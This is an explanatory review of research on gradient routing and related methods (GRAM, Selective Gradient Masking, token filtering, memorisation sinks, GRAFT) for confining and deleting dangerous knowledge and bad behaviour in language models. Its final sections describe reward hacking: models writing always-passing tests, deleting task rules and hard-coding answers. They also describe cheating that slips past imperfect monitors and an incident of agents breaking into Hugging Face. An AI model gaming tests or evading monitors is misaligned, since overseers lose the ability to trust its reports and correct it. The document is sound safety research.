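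Because α is negative, the original neurons learn to make "tree" less likely while the added neurons learn to make it more likely. Deleting the added neurons might therefore expose this suppression without removing any knowledge. To check, Cloud and colleagues compared their model with one that had never trained on forget stories. If suppression of the routed words were the whole explanation, their model's loss should have been especially high on those words. Instead, its loss was lower than the comparison model's on routed words and higher on the other words in forget stories. They describe these measurements as preliminary.

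The models' stories suggest, from only a few samples, that the routed model's knowledge of trees was damaged rather than completely removed. Given an opening about a big oak tree, the model that had never seen such stories treated the tree as a character called Bob, who goes to a shop to buy thread. The routed model wrote garbled sentences about squirrels on a branch. In a different story it wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", as if the word "tree" had been lost but its place in the sentence had been kept.

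### Virology in a larger model

Cloud and colleagues trained the paper's largest model, which had 0.7 billion parameters, on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus half of the biology forget set from the WMDP benchmark. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "influenza", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

Deleting those neurons did not remove virology selectively, and at this stage they looked more important for ordinary language than for viruses. The loss rose by 1.687 on the biology forget set and by 1.939 on general text. Since loss is logarithmic, these increases mean that the typical probability of the correct next token fell to about 19% of its earlier value for biology and 14% for general text.

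The difference between biology and general text appeared only after two rounds of retraining. The researchers first trained the damaged model for 32 steps on general text, without letting it use the deleted neurons, and then for up to 20 steps on two examples from the biology forget set. The loss was then 0.182 above its original value on biology and 0.032 above it on general text. Retraining had reversed about 89% of the damage to biology and 98% of the damage to general text. The remaining increase in loss means the correct token was about 17% less likely in biology and 3% less likely in general text.

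| Text | Increase in loss after deletion | Increase in loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Biology forget set | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Biology forget set, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| General text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The middle row is evidence of absorption, because most of the lasting damage was to tokens that the researchers had not routed. For the same reason, the method probably did more than teach the model to avoid 20 words.

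The size of the lasting effect is harder to judge. The repair on general text used 4,096 sequences and the biology retraining used two examples, so biology may have recovered less partly because it received less retraining. The virology experiment also had no control model like the one in the stories experiment. An attacker would have far more than two examples, and unlearning methods that looked successful have failed after retraining on 60 samples, so an increase of 0.182 after retraining on two is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. The experiment also measured how well the model predicts biology text, not how well it answers questions about dangerous biology.

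The toy model helps explain why deletion hurt performance on general text so much. Suppose the two paths must also learn a feature that no labelled example contains, such as ordinary grammar. Both paths learn it at the same rate, and each ends up with half. Gradient routing as Cloud and colleagues used it in language models keeps virology out of the ordinary neurons, but the reserved neurons can still learn ordinary language. Absorption can therefore move more of the virology into the reserved neurons without keeping other features out of them, and ablation must have both to remove virology without damaging other abilities.

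### What makes it hard to use

Cloud and colleagues say that the results depend heavily on which data they route, which part of the network they reserve and what values they give α. They compare making these choices to designing a network's architecture, which relies on intuition and trial runs. For example, the reserved part must be large enough for the material, but the model must also work without it. They reserved feed-forward neurons partly because deleting attention heads badly damaged performance on the retain set. In a post about the paper, they add that so much tuning might be too expensive for larger models.

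In the language models, they chose a mask for each token without looking at the words around it. One of the 20 virology tokens was "cell", so their method would also route that word in a sentence about prisons. Deception would be much harder to route this way because no particular word marks it. They describe finding practical ways to choose data for broad capabilities as an open problem. They also suspect that trying to confine many concepts to separate parts of the network would lead to high training loss.

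Cloud and colleagues think the most likely reason for the agenda to fail is that networks with useful internal structure would perform too poorly to compete with ordinarily trained ones. Separating entangled abilities would reduce performance further.

They also routed the behaviour of an agent in a small grid world, which *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) calls a toy setting. Later variants have used models with up to 32 billion parameters.

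## Does isolating dangerous knowledge survive poor labels and larger models?

Gradient routing works well when some labels are missing, and researchers have used it to train language models with up to 5 billion parameters from scratch. The evidence comes mainly from two systems that build on Cloud and colleagues' work, Selective Gradient Masking and gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). When labels are accurate, data filtering removes knowledge about as well as either system and is simpler to run. Routing is better when labels are incomplete, or when a developer wants a single model whose dangerous knowledge is available only to some users.

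Language models train on so much text that accurate labels are hard to get. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless. A developer who filtered with it would discard over 8% of the training data.

### Masking weights instead of activations

Selective Gradient Masking reserves a few attention heads and feed-forward neurons in every layer for the forget set. Each example's label determines how the network trains on it.

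| Label | Weights used to predict | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | all | reserved only |
| Safe | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| None | all | all |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on the examples labelled safe prepares the network for this, because it has to predict them without those weights. Cloud and colleagues' virology model was not trained this way, and deleting its reserved neurons badly damaged its ability to handle ordinary language until they retrained it.

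Cloud and colleagues also apply their masks in a different place, blocking the error signal at a layer's activations. Suppose a neuron with activation a writes to the residual stream through a weight w, and δ is the error signal arriving there from later layers. The gradient for w is aδ. Blocking the signal at a stops the weights that feed the neuron from learning, but it changes neither a nor δ, so w still learns from the forget example. This block also cuts off part of the signal to earlier layers, which disrupts the rest of training. Shilov and colleagues instead compute every gradient normally, then zero those of the unreserved weights before updating the network.

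A commenter on the forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raised an objection to routing in general. They expected gradients flowing back through the reserved weights to teach earlier layers the unwanted behaviour, and put the chance of significant learning at 63%. In Selective Gradient Masking, labelled examples can't do this because they leave all the unreserved weights unchanged, including those in earlier layers, but unlabelled examples can still teach those layers the behaviour.

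### How much Spanish leaks out

Shilov and colleagues started with an artificial task so that they could control the quality of the labels. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons for Spanish. A quarter of the English was labelled "safe" and the rest was unlabelled. They also left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a classifier that misses part of what it should find. They let both languages update the word embeddings because Spanish has many tokens of its own.

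Filtering starts to fail when it misses even a few stories. Whenever some Spanish was unlabelled, the masked model was worse at Spanish than a model trained on filtered data, which was the goal because Spanish stood in for dangerous knowledge. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model's Spanish loss was almost as high as if a perfect filter had removed the language. But it also learned English less well, and its final English loss was about what the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. In a wider set of runs, the team also mislabelled some English as Spanish. Masking had its largest advantage when the classifier caught 40–80% of the Spanish, and filtering matched masking only when the classifier caught all of the Spanish.

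The team then measured how much the unreserved weights had learned from the Spanish that nobody labelled. They trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, to see how much Spanish it takes to reach a given loss. Leakage is

(Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss)/(unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training).

In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965/144, or about 0.007. Filtering always has a leakage of 1, because a filtered model learns from missed examples as it does from any others. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more.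 Every model had the same number of reserved neurons and heads per layer, so more reserved space does not explain why the larger models leaked less.

These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make a model give Spanish words extremely low probabilities, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. The team corrected for this elsewhere in the paper by training a small adjustment to the output probabilities, but left it out when measuring leakage to simplify the comparison between model sizes. Spanish is also easy to isolate because it shares so little vocabulary with English.

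The experiment gives more direct evidence of absorption than earlier work. Shilov and colleagues took a masked model trained with perfect labels and computed, with all the masks off, how strongly each new example would change each group of weights relative to the group's size. Spanish stories mainly changed the reserved weights, and English stories mainly changed the unreserved weights. The separation was weaker within the unreserved weights, which received updates of similar size from both languages. The low leakage suggests that the Spanish updates to these weights taught the model little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues think the direction of those updates, which they did not measure, may explain this.

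### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The more realistic test used a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier labeled each article by topic, and the forget set was the articles labeled as biology, which contained 3.7% of the tokens. These labels have natural errors, since an article about a disease or a pesticide can contain a lot of biology. The team compared masking against two data filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

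They converted each loss into a compute penalty. A 38% penalty means an ordinary model could have reached the same loss with 38% less compute than its full training run.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

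The filters have negative penalties in the last column because all the runs had the same compute budget, which let the filtered models train more on the remaining subjects. Shilov and colleagues give the general penalty for masking as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Another commenter on the forum post thought leading companies would choose between routing and filtering based on performance. These results favour filtering on general knowledge.

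Masking's 38% loss on neighbouring subjects is more serious. Some loss is unavoidable, because a model that knows less biology will predict medical articles less well, but the weak filter lost only 7%. Masking did, however, remove more biology than either filter at any given level of performance on the neighbouring subjects.

To test whether the biology knowledge was gone, the team retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until its biology loss matched an ordinary model's. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and the strictly filtered and masked models each took 350, or about 92 million tokens.

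The masked model's slightly worse general knowledge might have slowed its relearning, so the team repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. The masked model took about as long to relearn the biology as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first. The team interprets this as a sign that the deletion had removed some of the biology only superficially.

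The masked model had learned little biology even before the team deleted the reserved weights, which were meant to hold that knowledge. Its compute penalty on biology was already 85%, probably because labelled articles could update only one attention head and 64 neurons per layer. In a looser version, the team reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles also update the word embeddings and the output weights of the feed-forward layers. The penalty was then 30% before deletion and 88% after. This version is a better basis for a model that only some users can consult about biology, though it leaves more biology knowledge after deletion.

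### A module for each subject

Such a model could save a great deal of training. Four categories of dangerous knowledge give 16 combinations that a developer might want to offer, and filtering would require training a separate model for each. GRAM, introduced in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), is designed to provide all 16 from one training run. The paper is a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic.

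GRAM adds a small module of extra neurons per subject to every feed-forward layer. If E₁ is the ordinary feed-forward layer, or core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules, the output for an input h is

E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. On virology text, the network uses the core and the virology module to make its prediction, and the module always learns from the result. Three settings control the rest of the training:

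- The auxiliary factor says how often to draw text from a specialised dataset, compared with its natural share.
- Auxiliary spread is the probability that a specialised batch also updates the core and the other shared weights, such as attention.
- Core robustness is the probability that a general batch runs with one random module switched on, which then learns from that batch too.

The last setting addresses a problem that *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) reports with Cloud and colleagues' gradient masking. Removing the reserved neurons damaged performance on other text, and the damage grew as training went on. The paper attributes this to co-adaptation. Even if the general neurons never learn from a reserved example, they train while the reserved neurons contribute to the output, so they come to depend on those neurons.

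Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio, which is similar to Shilov and colleagues' penalty except that lower values mean worse predictions. They fit a curve, L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α), to an ordinary model's loss on each subject after s training steps. They use the curve to estimate how many steps the ordinary model needed to reach another model's loss, then divide by the number of steps the curve gives for the ordinary model's final loss. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps, and a model with its virology module off predicts virology as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6.

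Loss falls very slowly late in training, so a large difference in steps can be a small difference in loss. For example, if α is 0.1 and s₀ is negligible, the loss 60% of the way through training is 0.6^(−0.1) times the final loss, or only about 5% higher. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model has lost 40% of what it knew.

Roland and colleagues tested small models trained on children's stories, with four of 48 topics as the specialised subjects. Letting specialised batches update the core improved performance on retained topics but weakened the removal. When these batches never updated the core, the compute ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.78 after retraining on them. When they always did, the ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97, so almost nothing remained of the removal after retraining. Performance on retained topics rose from 0.88 to 1.04.

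Core robustness works best at moderate values. At zero, the network performed well on general stories with every module off (a ratio of 0.98) but worse with one on (0.87), because the modules had not been trained on general text. When a module was on for every general batch, the network came to depend on it, and the ratio with every module off fell to 0.79.

The table gives compute ratios for moderate settings, averaged over configurations that keep different topics. The adapters are low-rank (LoRA). The team trained them on top of a frozen model whose training data included only the general stories.

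| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. The effect of MaxEnt, which unlearns by flattening the model's predictions, almost vanished after retraining. DEMix did badly because it has no shared core, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data. The stories also changed as hoped. When an opening described a boy hearing a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about a small alien if the module for alien encounters was on, and about tiny robots in the fields if it was off.

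### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format as the specialised ones, so that a model could not do better on virology merely by learning how papers are laid out.

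GRAM again came close to filtering's results on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects, even though the specialised batches updated the core half the time. It needed the compute of one ordinary training run, while filtering took five runs to produce five versions. When retrained on a removed subject, GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering, and MaxEnt again lost most of its effect.

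Plain adapters did about as well as GRAM when only one was on. Turning on all four at once made the adapters worse at every subject, whereas GRAM's virology performance stayed the same. GRAM had never trained with all its modules on, and Roland and colleagues cannot clearly explain this advantage. The kind of module does not seem to be responsible. When they swapped the two kinds of module between the methods in models with 100 million parameters, giving GRAM adapters in place of its extra neurons, the results depended almost entirely on the training method. They also warn that their setup favoured adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn from larger amounts of specialised data.

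The meaning of "close to filtering" depends on what the filter removed. Roland and colleagues trained their filtered models without the specialised papers but still used FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages. Another team chose the same collection because it has enough biomedical text to teach a model some medicine. Some of the virus knowledge that remained after filtering, or with GRAM's module off, therefore probably came from the general data. To remove that knowledge too, a developer would need labels for the web pages.

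### When half the labels are missing

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with poorer labels by randomly removing half the labels when training models with 400 million parameters. On unlabelled batches, they turned on every module and updated every weight. When they tested filtering and adapters, they treated unlabelled text as general text. They had to shrink GRAM's modules from about 10% of the size of an ordinary feed-forward layer to 1.25% for it to perform well.

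With the four subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its ratio on general text was slightly lower, 0.96 compared with 0.99. The likely reason is absorption, although Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly.

Removing labels at random is a mild kind of error, because every type of virology text still appears among the labelled examples. A real classifier might miss every document of one type, such as laboratory protocols written in another language, and then no labelled example would draw them into the module. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question, and *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* distinguishes random label noise from a monitor with systematic blind spots. Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment provides some evidence about non-random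 errors, since its labels came from a real classifier and masking still removed more biology than either filter.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

In the largest test, Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They scaled the data with model size and kept the specialised text at 1% of the general text. They compared configurations that kept virology and removed the other subjects. The results for GRAM and adapters stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and for all three methods the compute ratio on the removed subjects fell as models grew.

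Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any subject mostly by learning general language, which general text can teach them. Larger models get more of their improvement from facts about the subject, which they can't learn without the specialised data. With the subject removed, larger models still predict text about it better than smaller models do. The falling ratio means only that they are further behind an ordinary model of their own size.

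Resistance to retraining also seemed to improve with size, but this is partly a result of how the team measured it. They always retrained on 512 passages, or about half a million tokens per subject. That is roughly 22% of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data and 0.2% in the largest's. An attacker with a fixed amount of text would face the same disadvantage, but one who could collect more for a larger model would not. Half a million tokens is also a small amount for retraining. Shilov and colleagues needed about 175 times as many to bring their masked model back to an ordinary model's biology loss. Roland and colleagues say that their test represents a limited adversary, and that even filtered models should partly recover with much more data.

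The results for the largest models are also less certain. The team trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, compared with three at smaller sizes, so there is no measure of how much the results vary between runs at the larger sizes. At 5 billion, GRAM performed better on virology, the retained subject, than the trend predicted. Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in training. Large batches go through the network in several pieces. In the smaller GRAM runs, all the pieces in a batch contained the same kind of text, such as virology or general text. This weakened the modules, so the team compensated by showing the network specialised text three or four times as often. At 5 billion, they fixed the problem by mixing different kinds of text within each batch, but kept the extra specialised text.

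A check at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. Mixing raised the ratio on the retained subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely changed the ratio on the removed subjects, from 0.70 to 0.69. The check used only one run with mixing and one without, and the team has not confirmed why uniform batches hurt GRAM more than other methods. On their graph, they marked the value they would have expected at 5 billion parameters as a guess. The removal trend looks more reliable than the retention trend, but its last two points come from one run each.

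### Filtering single tokens

Both systems are alternatives to filters that remove whole articles or datasets, and filters are improving as well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens. Medicine was their forget set, and they wanted to keep biology, a neighbouring subject. They trained a small classifier to flag medical tokens using the words on both sides, so that it could tell a virus in a patient from one in a computer. They then stopped the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens, and in one version also replaced them with a placeholder so that the model never saw them.

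For any given loss on medicine, removing tokens did less harm to biology than removing documents. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These results aren't directly comparable to GRAM's, though they look far stronger, because Rathi and Radford removed medical text from the whole training set and estimated the ratio from ordinary models of different sizes instead of from a single training run.

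After instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions and follow requests, the models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop on subjects outside biology and medicine. Another model graded their free-form answers to common health questions and marked them correct at most a tenth as often as an ordinary model's. In a relearning test at the largest size, models trained with placeholders needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model to regain ordinary medical performance.

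Token filtering is still sensitive to poor labels. The classifier disagreed with the reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of its labels, even small increases in error made filtering much less effective. They address this by setting the threshold low, so that the filter catches nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, and relying on a larger model to learn the harmless subjects from what remains. This lowers performance and requires spare compute and data.

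The effect of scale on imperfect filters is uncertain. Rathi and Radford found that filtering with the same classifier worked better in larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite data-poisoning research in which the number of malicious examples needed to influence a model stayed about the same as models grew. If dangerous knowledge behaves the same way, larger models will need more accurate filters, because a filter will miss more examples in a larger dataset. Rathi and Radford accept that their trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous ability from a few missed samples. Routing would then have its greatest advantage, provided leakage keeps falling beyond the 64 million parameters at which Shilov and colleagues measured it.

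The two approaches can be combined. Gradient routing can treat each token differently, as Cloud and colleagues did with a list of words, and a classifier that reads the context could supply better labels than their list. Stopping a model from learning to predict flagged tokens is equivalent to gradient routing with no reserved part of the network to route them to. Adding that part would give the model a separate place to store what it learns from dangerous tokens the classifier missed.

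### Isolating one article among millions

Ghosal and colleagues isolate much smaller pieces of knowledge without blocking any gradients. They began with passages that a model memorises because they occur many times in its training data. In their method, called memorisation sinks, most neurons in each feed-forward layer are shared and the rest form a pool. Each passage has an identifier that always switches on the same subset of the pool and leaves the other pool neurons off.

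The shared neurons learn from every passage but don't memorise them, because the passages interfere with each other. Each time a passage appears, the shared neurons learn some of its wording, and then updates from all the other passages partly erase it. The passage's own neurons are active far less often, so they keep what they learn. Once they predict the passage well, little error is left for the shared neurons to correct.

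In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, switching off the pool closed at least half the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. The models still performed about as well on new stories as ordinary models trained on the repeated stories. The method still worked when up to 10% of repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it worked much less well at 50%.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) extended this to all of Wikipedia. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million articles and treated each article as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000, of which each article used 100. A random number generator seeded with the article's title chose the 100. To test removal, they switched off an article's neurons and used those of the most similar article instead.

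They scored each fact by dividing the probability of the right answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, and counted it as known if the ratio was above 1. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article, except those that a model retrained without the article could also infer. It kept facts that other articles also contained. Two unlearning methods, gradient ascent and NPO, damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate. In another experiment, the team treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's neurons off, the model relearned the text about as slowly as one that had never seen the books, whereas retraining reversed NPO within 10 steps.

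Memorisation sinks are impressively precise, but they aren't designed to remove dangerous capabilities. The shared neurons learn whatever many sources have in common, so if the method for growing a virus is spread over hundreds of papers, removing one paper would leave it in place. A developer could treat all of virology as one source, but would then need to label virology text, as with GRAM. Roland and colleagues think it may matter that GRAM, unlike memorisation sinks, often stops specialised text from updating the shared weights. Their experiment with story topics supports this, since retraining undid almost all of the removal when every specialised batch could update those weights. Shilov and colleagues tried a version of their own method that resembles memorisation sinks, with masks on only the first half of each feed-forward layer. It kept more general knowledge, but its overall trade-off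 was worse than with full masking or filtering.

Switching an article off also doesn't delete it. Anyone with the weights and the title could regenerate the article's mask and switch its neurons back on. This matters mainly when a company releases the weights rather than running the model on its own servers. The developer can prevent reactivation by setting those neurons to zero, but other articles use them too. Each deletion removes 1.25% of the remaining pool on average, so about 55 deletions would use up half of it. GRAM's modules don't overlap, so a developer can delete one without touching the others.

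### Towards a deployed model

Shilov et al. and Roland et al. measured removal by how well a model predicts text, not by what someone could do with the model. Models that predict text better usually perform better on tasks, but a model could become worse at predicting virology papers and still keep the few facts an attacker needs. Shilov et al. say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities. GRAM's largest models might be large enough, and Rathi and Radford got clear results on medical questions with 1.8 billion parameters.

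Nobody has yet reported how instruction tuning affects GRAM's modules or Ghosal and colleagues' article-specific neurons. Roland and colleagues think it could either strengthen or weaken the separation. A developer would have to decide which modules to turn on during this tuning, and training on answers about virology might teach the core some of the knowledge meant for the virology module.

An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. A model without virology in its weights may still be able to use its general biology to follow a virology paper pasted into the prompt. Data filtering is vulnerable to this, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be as well, so they propose it as one layer of defence among several.

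This general biology is the hardest part of the problem. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. Better labels would not help, because the same sentence can be useful to a vaccine researcher and to an attacker. GRAM would also make a company's training system more complicated. Anthropic has not used it in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

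## Can deception and other bad behaviour be isolated as knowledge can?

Researchers have isolated one kind of bad behaviour, cheating on tasks with flawed grading, well enough to remove most of it by deleting a small set of weights. But nobody seems to have published an attempt to confine deception to a chosen part of a network. Cloud and colleagues named the capacity for deception as a target when they introduced gradient routing, though they did not test the method on it.

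Behaviour is harder to label than knowledge. A false statement can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story, depending on what the model was trying to do. *The Point of No Return* (2026) notes that human judgements of deception are noisy, and that many datasets rely on them.

Behaviour also appears only when the model acts. Developers often shape it with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The model's habits therefore determine what it trains on next. If a label changes the score, it also changes those habits, and the model may learn to misbehave in cases the label doesn't cover.

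Finally, the model must still work as an agent after a deletion. Cloud and colleagues warn that deleting part of a policy, the rule by which a model chooses its actions, does not generally leave coherent behaviour.

### Two goals on a small grid

Cloud and colleagues' own test used an agent that moves around a five-by-five grid. One square holds a diamond and another a ghost, and an episode ends when the agent reaches either one or after 32 steps. They wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but the training program could identify the object on only some squares, and the agent could see which ones. No reward can specify the right behaviour, because the program cannot distinguish a ghost from a diamond on the other squares.

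The network had two experts and a gate that set how much each contributed. When an episode ended on a checked square, only the expert for the object on that square learned from it, and the gate learned to favour that expert. All other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers used the diamond expert alone.

This worked better than two alternatives even when the program checked only 1% of squares. At 5%, the diamond expert did about as well as the alternatives did at 30%. One alternative was ordinary training with a penalty for ghosts on checked squares, which taught the agent to avoid those ghosts and seek out nearby ones on unchecked squares. The other trained only on the checked episodes and never learned the task, however long it ran. One per cent still amounts to about 100,000 labelled outcomes, because training lasted 328 million steps, or at least 10 million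 episodes.

Researchers who later reproduced the experiment found that a simple change to ordinary training, early stopping, removed most of routing's advantage. The penalised agent did well at first, then got worse as it learned to exploit the unchecked squares. The researchers therefore held some of the labelled episodes out of training (half of them, in one test at 1%) and used them to pick the best version of the agent. Ordinary training then did roughly as well as routing overall and slightly worse at 1%.

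Early stopping needs held-out episodes that resemble the ones the agent will face. These were easy to get in the gridworld because the program chose the checked squares at random, but they would be harder to get if the unchecked cases were also the difficult ones. The gridworld shows that routing can separate two goals using few labels, but not that an agent needs this separation to behave well.

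### Routing around an imperfect monitor

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applies the idea to language models with a method called GRAFT. GRAFT targets reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend, such as by rewriting a test so that any answer passes. Leading companies report this behaviour in their own models. According to the paper, reward hacking has caused real incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

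Developers can watch for reward hacking with a monitor, which may be another model or a simple program that searches for telltale words. If they lower the score of every answer the monitor flags, but the monitor misses some kinds of cheating, training rewards the model for cheating in those ways. GRAFT leaves the scores unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which weights to update on each answer.

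The original model stays frozen, and every layer gains two small groups of new neurons, a kept adapter and a discarded adapter. In the 8-billion-parameter model that the team used, the two together added about 0.7% to its size. Each training step has four parts:

1. With both adapters on, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the environment scores them.
2. The monitor flags the answers in which it detects cheating.
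3. Unflagged answers update both adapters. Flagged answers update only the discarded one, at double strength.
4. With only the kept adapter on, the model practises on separate tasks where it can't cheat, and these update the kept adapter. The team calls this anchoring.

After training, the developer deletes the discarded adapter.

Doubling the strength in the third part keeps the total pressure to learn flagged behaviour the same as in ordinary training. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than unflagged cheating, so the monitor would in effect penalise the cheating it flags.

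GRAFT also changes how the RL algorithm compares answers. Normally, training reinforces an answer according to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two flagged answers score 1 and two unflagged answers score 1 and 0. The average is 0.75, so before the division the unflagged answers get 0.25 and −0.75. The kept adapter learns only from those two, so on balance it is discouraged from whatever the model did. GRAFT averages over the unflagged answers alone, which gives 0.5 and −0.5.

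The team used extra neurons because low-rank adapters separated the behaviours less well. Adding two such adapters to a weight matrix W gives W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. The loss depends only on this sum, so if the adapters had full rank, both would receive the same gradient, and every unflagged answer would change them in the same way.

### What was left after deletion

The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B on an arithmetic game. A prompt might give the numbers 44, 19 and 35 and ask for an expression that uses each once to make 98. The model returns two files, one with its expression and one with the test, and earns full reward if the expression passes. It can cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule about using each number once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every always-passing test and nothing else.

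With ordinary RL, the model wrote tests that always pass for most problems. Penalizing answers flagged by the monitor stopped this, but the model learned to remove the rule instead, and did so in about 26% of its answers. A developer relying on the monitor would have concluded that this model never cheated.

With both adapters on, the GRAFT model wrote tests that always pass in up to 38% of its answers. After the deletion it cheated in 1.6%, below its starting rate of 4.7%. Most of the reduction came from routing, since a version that updated both adapters on every answer still cheated about 22% of the time after the same deletion. The GRAFT model also got better at solving the problems honestly, by about 16 percentage points according to the paper's main text and 19 according to an appendix.

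The result is weak evidence of absorption, though. The discarded adapter did not have to absorb the kinds of cheating that the monitor missed, because the model hardly learned them. The model could already earn full reward easily with the detectable trick, and it rarely tried another. When the team changed the game so that cheating was possible on only half the prompts, a much simpler method, inoculation prompting, did as well as GRAFT. Inoculation prompting means telling the model to cheat during training and dropping the instruction afterwards.

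Six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model test absorption better, because in some of them the model kept producing undetectable cheating throughout training. In one task, the model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flawed reward adds a bonus for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor misses only "indeed", so a penalised model learns to say "indeed" consistently. Across the six tasks, penalties and filtering left high rates of undetectable cheating. GRAFT left the least cheating of any method, though the penalised models often did better at the task.

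The team then made the monitor randomly miss some of the cheating it could normally detect. GRAFT led to less cheating than a penalty at every detection rate tested, and often reduced it substantially even when the monitor flagged only a tenth of the detectable cases.

As feared, performance on the toy tasks also suffered after the deletion when there was no anchoring. It fell to nearly zero in two tasks and below the untrained model's in a third. Suitable anchor tasks were hard to design for such a small model, so the team anchored on the same tasks, with a penalty for flagged answers. The monitor therefore did affect the reward in these experiments, although on only a fifth of the samples. In one version of a sorting task, the model came to cheat on every prompt, so GRAFT had no honest answers to reinforce.

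The cheating learned by the discarded adapter carried over mainly to tasks with similar prompts. On programming problems with the same two-file format as the arithmetic game, the model cheated 39.6% of the time with both adapters on, mostly by writing the expected answers straight into its code, which the arithmetic game doesn't allow. Deleting the adapter lowered the rate to 9.9%, slightly below the original model's 11.5%. But in four of five variants with less similar prompts, the adapter hardly affected cheating, and deleting it reduced task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter had therefore learned useful skills as well as cheating, as expected when honest answers update both adapters.

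In the largest experiment, the team trained Qwen3-32B without RL, using recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings showed cheating, and the team labelled a random 20% of those. When prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a version of GRAFT without routing cheated on about 80%. Without the instruction to cheat, the cheating rate stayed below about 5% for almost every method, and the version without routing solved more tasks correctly than GRAFT did. Each result comes from a single training run.

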